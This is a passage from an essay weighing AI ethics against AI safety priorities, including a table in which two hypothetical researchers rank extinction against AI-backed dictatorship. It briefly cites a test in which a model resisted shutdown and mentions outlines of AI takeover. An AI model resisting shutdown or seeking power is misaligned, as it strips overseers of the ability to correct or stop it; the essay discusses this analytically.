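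The evidence about governments and money is mixed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers as well as dangerous capabilities. The Humanity AI foundations pledged $500 million in 2025, two years after extinction became a mainstream topic, though we can't know what they would have pledged otherwise. But the *International AI Safety Report*, which is written for governments, did stop covering some present harms when it dropped bias, privacy and copyright.

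Silva and Oduro say that AI safety has drawn political attention away from harms that people already suffer. In their count, safety papers overtook ethics papers, but the conferences accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so the number of safety papers could grow without displacing ethics papers.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. If they are right, safety campaigners have a practical reason to talk about the harms their critics care about.

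Proof of distraction wouldn't establish premise 4 by itself. A hospital that moves nurses from a minor injuries clinic to a ward of dying patients neglects the clinic, but may be right to do so. Whether safety researchers are right to make a similar choice depends on how likely and how bad the larger danger is.

### Two researchers with the same evidence

Brennan thinks the dispute between Torres and longtermists is about facts, and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it." On this view, people should worry about AI if it might cause extinction in thirty years, and worry more about climate change if it won't. This goes too far, because two people can agree on every probability and still set different priorities.

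Two hypothetical researchers, Ines and Paul, have read the same papers and seen the same experiments. Each has to advise a donor who will spend $10 million on preventing either extinction or a lasting dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power. They estimate the value of spending the money on each disaster by multiplying its chance of happening this century, its badness (with extinction fixed at 100), and the share of the risk that $10 million would remove. Ines puts extinction first, while Paul puts dictatorship first, and the table gives three separate reasons he might have. All the numbers are invented.

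| Who is judging | Preventing extinction | Preventing dictatorship |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 10% × 100 × 0.1% = 0.010 | 10% × 40 × 0.1% = 0.004 |
| Paul, if he thinks dictatorship is worse than extinction | 10% × 100 × 0.1% = 0.010 | 10% × 150 × 0.1% = 0.015 |
| Paul, if he thinks extinction is less likely than Ines does | 3% × 100 × 0.1% = 0.003 | 10% × 40 × 0.1% = 0.004 |
| Paul, if he thinks money achieves more against dictatorship | 10% × 100 × 0.1% = 0.010 | 10% × 40 × 0.5% = 0.020 |

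Ines and Paul differ first in their values. Ines thinks life under a dictator would usually still be worth living, and that extinction would also end everything people might have achieved. Paul thinks centuries of fear and cruelty would be worse than no life at all. No experiment could show that either is wrong, even if Ines openly values a great technological future.

Ines and Paul can assign different probabilities because the evidence is weak. Ines sees a model resist shutdown in a test and takes it as an early sign of power-seeking. Paul suspects that the test's designers gave the model confusing instructions. Either reading could be reasonable until someone repeats the test with clearer instructions, and then both should revise their probabilities in the same direction.

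In the last row, Paul agrees with Ines that extinction is as likely as dictatorship and two and a half times as bad. He still recommends spending the money on preventing dictatorship, because few people work on that and he expects the first projects to achieve a lot. Ines might answer that most of those projects are political campaigns, which often fail, whereas technical work on alignment has produced methods that companies use. They could settle some of this disagreement by looking at particular proposals.

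Loi and colleagues would probably reject the whole table because it puts a person's dignity on the same scale as a number of deaths. Someone who agrees with them could still prefer to work against dictatorship, arguing that people have a right to govern themselves and that researchers who build AI have a duty not to help anyone take that right away. That would also be a reasoned judgement, though a donor might find it harder to compare with other proposals.

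A ranking can still be unreasonable. Suppose new research convinces Ines that AI will be much easier to control, and she lowers her estimate of extinction from 10% to 2%. The value of preventing it falls to 0.002, half the value she gives to preventing dictatorship. If nothing else has changed, she should change her advice. If she instead finds a new reason to keep extinction first, and does so again after the next good news, her ranking depends on something other than the evidence, as the young Yudkowsky's plan to build AI at once did.

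Ines would also be inconsistent if she counted trillions of unborn people when assessing extinction but only people now alive when assessing a permanent dictatorship, which would oppress future generations too. She would be applying inconsistent standards of proof if she accepted a rough outline of how AI could take over but refused to take a coup seriously until someone specified who would lead it and which troops would take part. If her love of technology explained these inconsistencies, it would be the kind of bias that critics describe.

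Paul's ranking could be biased even if critics of AI safety would prefer it. He may have chosen power concentration because it is easier to explain to his friends, or because the donor had already hinted at that answer. He may also dislike technology billionaires and raise his estimate of the risk of dictatorship in response to their foolish remarks.
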